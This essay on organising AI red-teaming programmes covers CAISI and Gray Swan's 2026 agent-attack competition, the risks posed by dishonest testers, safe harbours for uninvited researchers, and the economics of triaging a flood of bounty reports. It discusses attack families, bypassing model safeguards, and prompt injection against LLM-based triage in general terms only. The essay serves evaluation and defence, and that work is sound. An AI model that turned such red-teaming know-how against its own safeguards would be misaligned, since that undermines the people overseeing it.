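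*Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), explains that CAISI took part because attackers adapt to each new defence. Testing against a fixed list of old attacks therefore soon makes models look safer than they are. A competition supplies new attacks from people who have a reason to keep trying.

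### Five ways to harm the process

A hostile tester can damage a programme in several ways, and each requires a different control.

| Harm | Main controls | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping or selling a finding | Disclosure terms, logging | Testers can develop the attack elsewhere |
| Extracting dangerous material | Graded access, identity checks, logging | A vetted person can still misuse what they learn |
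| Inventing a failure | Independent reproduction | Rare but real failures may look invented |
| Submitting one finding repeatedly | Identity checks, grouping similar reports | Several people can share the finding |
| Gaming the prize rules | Payment for each distinct, confirmed flaw | The organiser decides what counts as distinct |

Withholding a flaw does the most damage when only one person knows about it. In the 2026 competition, Dziemian and colleagues identified five families of attack that worked widely with small changes. Nine people contributed to one family, so the organisers would probably have learned of it even if one of them had withheld it. Each of the other four came from a single entrant. If that entrant had sold the attack instead of submitting it, the other contestants might not have reported it.

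Disclosure terms usually require testers to report a flaw promptly and keep the details confidential while the developer fixes it. These terms work best on testers who can be sued or who want to take part again. Logging adds some protection because the organiser can search the logs for successful attacks that testers never reported. But someone who plans to sell an attack can practise on a public version of the model instead. Logs may also contain painful personal experiences that testers used to probe for prejudice, so organisers should limit who can read them and for how long.

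Graded access reduces the harm from testers who want the dangerous material itself. A developer could let anyone test a released model with its normal safeguards, using stand-in tasks like ARIA's. People who had verified their identity and submitted sound reports could also test unreleased models. Only a few supervised specialists would test a model's knowledge of weapons with safeguards off. The identity checks would exclude some honest people, but they could still test released models.

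Reproducing reported failures is the best defence against invented ones, but it is harder with language models than with ordinary software because a model may give different answers to the same prompt. If a real attack works one time in ten, a reviewer who tries it once has a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Trying it 20 times lowers that chance to 12%. In the 2026 competition, the judges assessed each attack once. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks did not always work when repeated against the same model, and they acknowledge that one trial can mislead.

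Judging an attack on a single trial also makes cheating easier. If an automatic judge wrongly accepts 1% of worthless submissions, someone who submits 100 different ones has a 63% chance of winning at least one prize. Confirming each success with several further trials before paying would remove most of that reward. Organisers could also base the payment on how often the attack works, as long as a rare but very dangerous failure still earned a fair sum.

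Reviewers can reproduce a reply exactly and still disagree about whether it is offensive. STAR's results suggest that reviewers from outside a group would confirm fewer hate speech reports than reviewers from within it. If testers were paid only for confirmed reports, those from that group would then earn less for the same work and might stop reporting. A programme that pays for such reports should therefore match some of the reviewers to the group concerned, and pay testers for careful work even if reviewers don't confirm their reports.

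The organiser also has to control what it discloses. Gray Swan gave developers the attacks on their own models and gave government institutes in the United States and Britain the full data, but withheld most of the attack texts from the public. It did publish 95 attacks on Qwen, a model that anyone can download, after finding that they did not work on any of the closed models tested. This choice helps independent researchers but protects users of the closed models better than users of Qwen.

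### A safe harbour for uninvited testers

Many people test AI systems without an invitation, and they risk losing their accounts. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) points out that leading developers' terms of service forbid much of this work. Bans on bypassing a model's safeguards apply to researchers testing those safeguards as well as to criminals. The paper says that suspensions by OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had interrupted public-interest research. In one case, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was showing that its image generator copied existing work.

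Longpre and colleagues proposed two voluntary commitments. Under a *legal safe harbour*, a developer promises not to sue testers who act in good faith and follow published rules. In the United States, the developer would give up claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, and under a copyright law that forbids bypassing technical protections. Under a *technical safe harbour*, the developer also promises not to suspend these testers' accounts, and to restore any it suspends by mistake.

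In return, testers would have to test only the systems covered by the rules, avoid harming users, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If they came across someone's private data, they would have to stop, report it and delete their copies. The promise could not protect testers from criminal prosecution, and in some places merely generating certain kinds of image is a crime.

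By March 2024, OpenAI had read a draft of the proposal and extended its existing safe harbour to cover academic research on model safety as well as security research, although Longpre and colleagues thought the wording still left some doubt about what it covered. Meta and Anthropic had safe harbours for traditional security work at that time, but kept the sole right to decide who was acting in good faith. These commitments are voluntary, so a tester has to read the developer's current terms before relying on them.

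Developers have reason to fear that such promises would shield misuse, since a criminal could claim to be a researcher when caught. Longpre and colleagues answer that protection would depend on what people did, whatever they called themselves. Anyone who sold a flaw or used it against others would break the rules and could still be sued.

This answer is convincing for the legal promise, which does not unlock anything in the model, but weaker for the technical one. Suspending an account can stop someone halfway through extracting dangerous instructions, while a later investigation would start after they had read them. According to the paper, the main difficulty with the technical safe harbour is telling researchers from malicious users. A developer could reasonably offer the legal promise to everybody and reserve exemption from suspension for people vetted beforehand. For everyone else, a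 quick appeal would at least limit the damage from mistaken suspensions.

Vetting people beforehand raises the opposite worry, that companies will choose their own critics. Longpre and colleagues report that researchers had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to join its access programmes, and that people without contacts might never receive a reply. This evidence comes from informal conversations among people who wanted better access, and Longpre and colleagues call their own sample skewed. Still, a company has an obvious interest in admitting friendly testers, and if it refuses someone without explanation, outsiders cannot tell whether the reason was caution or favouritism.

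One proposed solution is to let trusted universities, non-profits or public bodies approve testers. Each organisation would receive its own access keys, choose who could use them, and answer for any misuse. The University of Michigan has already acted as an intermediary for researchers who wanted data from Meta's social networks. Being responsible for misuse gives an organisation a reason to check testers properly. But it may also make the organisation cautious about unknown applicants, so an independent tester without a university post could be no better off.

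Companies might also choose only intermediaries that rarely criticise them. The rules that keep evaluators independent on an oversight panel would help, especially if someone other than the developer chose the intermediaries. Longpre and colleagues suggest that companies that refuse to share control should at least publish their criteria, answer applicants by a deadline and give reasons for their decisions. If companies also published how many applicants they rejected and why, outsiders could see whether they turned critics away more often than others.

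### When reports arrive faster than anyone can read them

Safe harbours and open enrolment both depend on somebody reading the reports. Software companies have tested this for years through bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding security flaws. In January 2026, curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data, closed its bounty after receiving many worthless reports, often written with AI. In March, submissions to Bugcrowd, which runs bounties for other organisations, rose fourfold.

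Submissions can rise without a rise in abuse. Suppose a programme receives 100 reports a month, 20 of them real, and spends an hour reviewing each report. If submissions quadruple and all the new ones are worthless, reviewers must work 20 hours for each real flaw instead of five. If the new reports are as good as the old ones, reviewers will find 80 real flaws, and the difficulty will be fixing them all. Bugcrowd's fourfold rise does not show which happened. Curl's closure is stronger evidence that worthless reports can overwhelm a programme, but curl is a volunteer project with far fewer reviewers than a large AI company.

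AI changes the sums for the person submitting. With a bounty of \$1,000 and a 1% chance of success, a report is worth \$10 on average. Few people would spend a day writing it, but many might let an AI system produce it for a few cents. If $b$ is the bounty, $q$ the chance that reviewers accept the report and $c$ the cost of writing it, a person who cares only about money will submit whenever

$$qb>c.$$

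As $c$ falls towards zero, submitting almost anything becomes profitable. An organiser can respond by lowering $b$, limiting how many reports each person may submit, charging for bad reports, or making reports easier to check.

| Response | Whom it deters | Who may be lost | Who is hardly affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment | People who want easy money | Skilled testers who cannot afford to work unpaid | Saboteurs and people seeking fame |
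| Reputation limits | New accounts that submit in bulk | Honest newcomers | Attackers who have built up a good record |
| Deposits | People who expect most reports to fail | Poor testers and those with unusual concerns | Well-funded saboteurs |
| Automated triage | People who submit copies or obvious nonsense | Testers who report unfamiliar harms | Attackers who learn what the software accepts |

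Ending payment, as curl did, is simple and removes the financial reason for worthless reports, but it makes selling a real flaw more attractive. For an AI developer, it would probably also change who takes part, since an employed security researcher can more easily work a weekend unpaid than somebody with two jobs. Paying by the hour, as STAR did, avoids rewarding false claims. It suits a recruited group better than an open website, where anyone could log in and be paid for doing nothing.

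Reputation limits let people submit more reports as reviewers confirm their earlier ones. They work poorly when newcomers need many attempts. The 414 less active entrants in the 2026 competition averaged about 20 submissions and 2.5 successes each, so a limit of three submissions would have prevented many of those successes. Reputation limits can also penalise sincere dissenters, as other systems based on past agreement do.

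A deposit works directly on the odds. If the person loses a deposit of $d$ whenever reviewers reject the report, submitting pays only when

$$qb>c+(1-q)d.$$

In the earlier example, a deposit of \$20 turns an average gain of \$10 into a loss of almost \$10. A tester with a 50% chance of success would still gain \$490 on average. But a deposit would exclude some people who cannot pay. The organiser would also gain money by rejecting sound reports, unless it gave the lost deposits to charity or let someone independent hear appeals. A smaller deposit, with free entry for anyone vouched for by a community organisation, would keep more of these people but also admit some bad reports.

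When a failure is easy to define, automated triage is the response that excludes the fewest people, because the organiser does the work and honest testers do nothing extra. Software can rerun an attack, compare it with earlier ones and send only new, repeatable failures to a person. It should group attacks by what they do as well as by their wording, or it may count 63 variations of one attack as 63 discoveries. If a language model reads the reports, it also needs protection from prompt injection, since testers in these programmes are practised at writing such attacks.

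The same software would handle an unfamiliar harm badly, so an AI developer needs to offer testers two ways to submit reports. Testers could send attacks with a clear test of success to a platform that reruns them automatically and pays for each distinct flaw. The platform would need no deposit and could allow many submissions per person, because rejecting a false report would take little work. People, including some from the communities concerned, would review complaints about insults, bad advice or anything else the organisers had not foreseen. Their time is scarce, so this route would need a limit on reports per person. Paying recruited testers a small fixed amount would give them less reason to exaggerate than offering a large prize.
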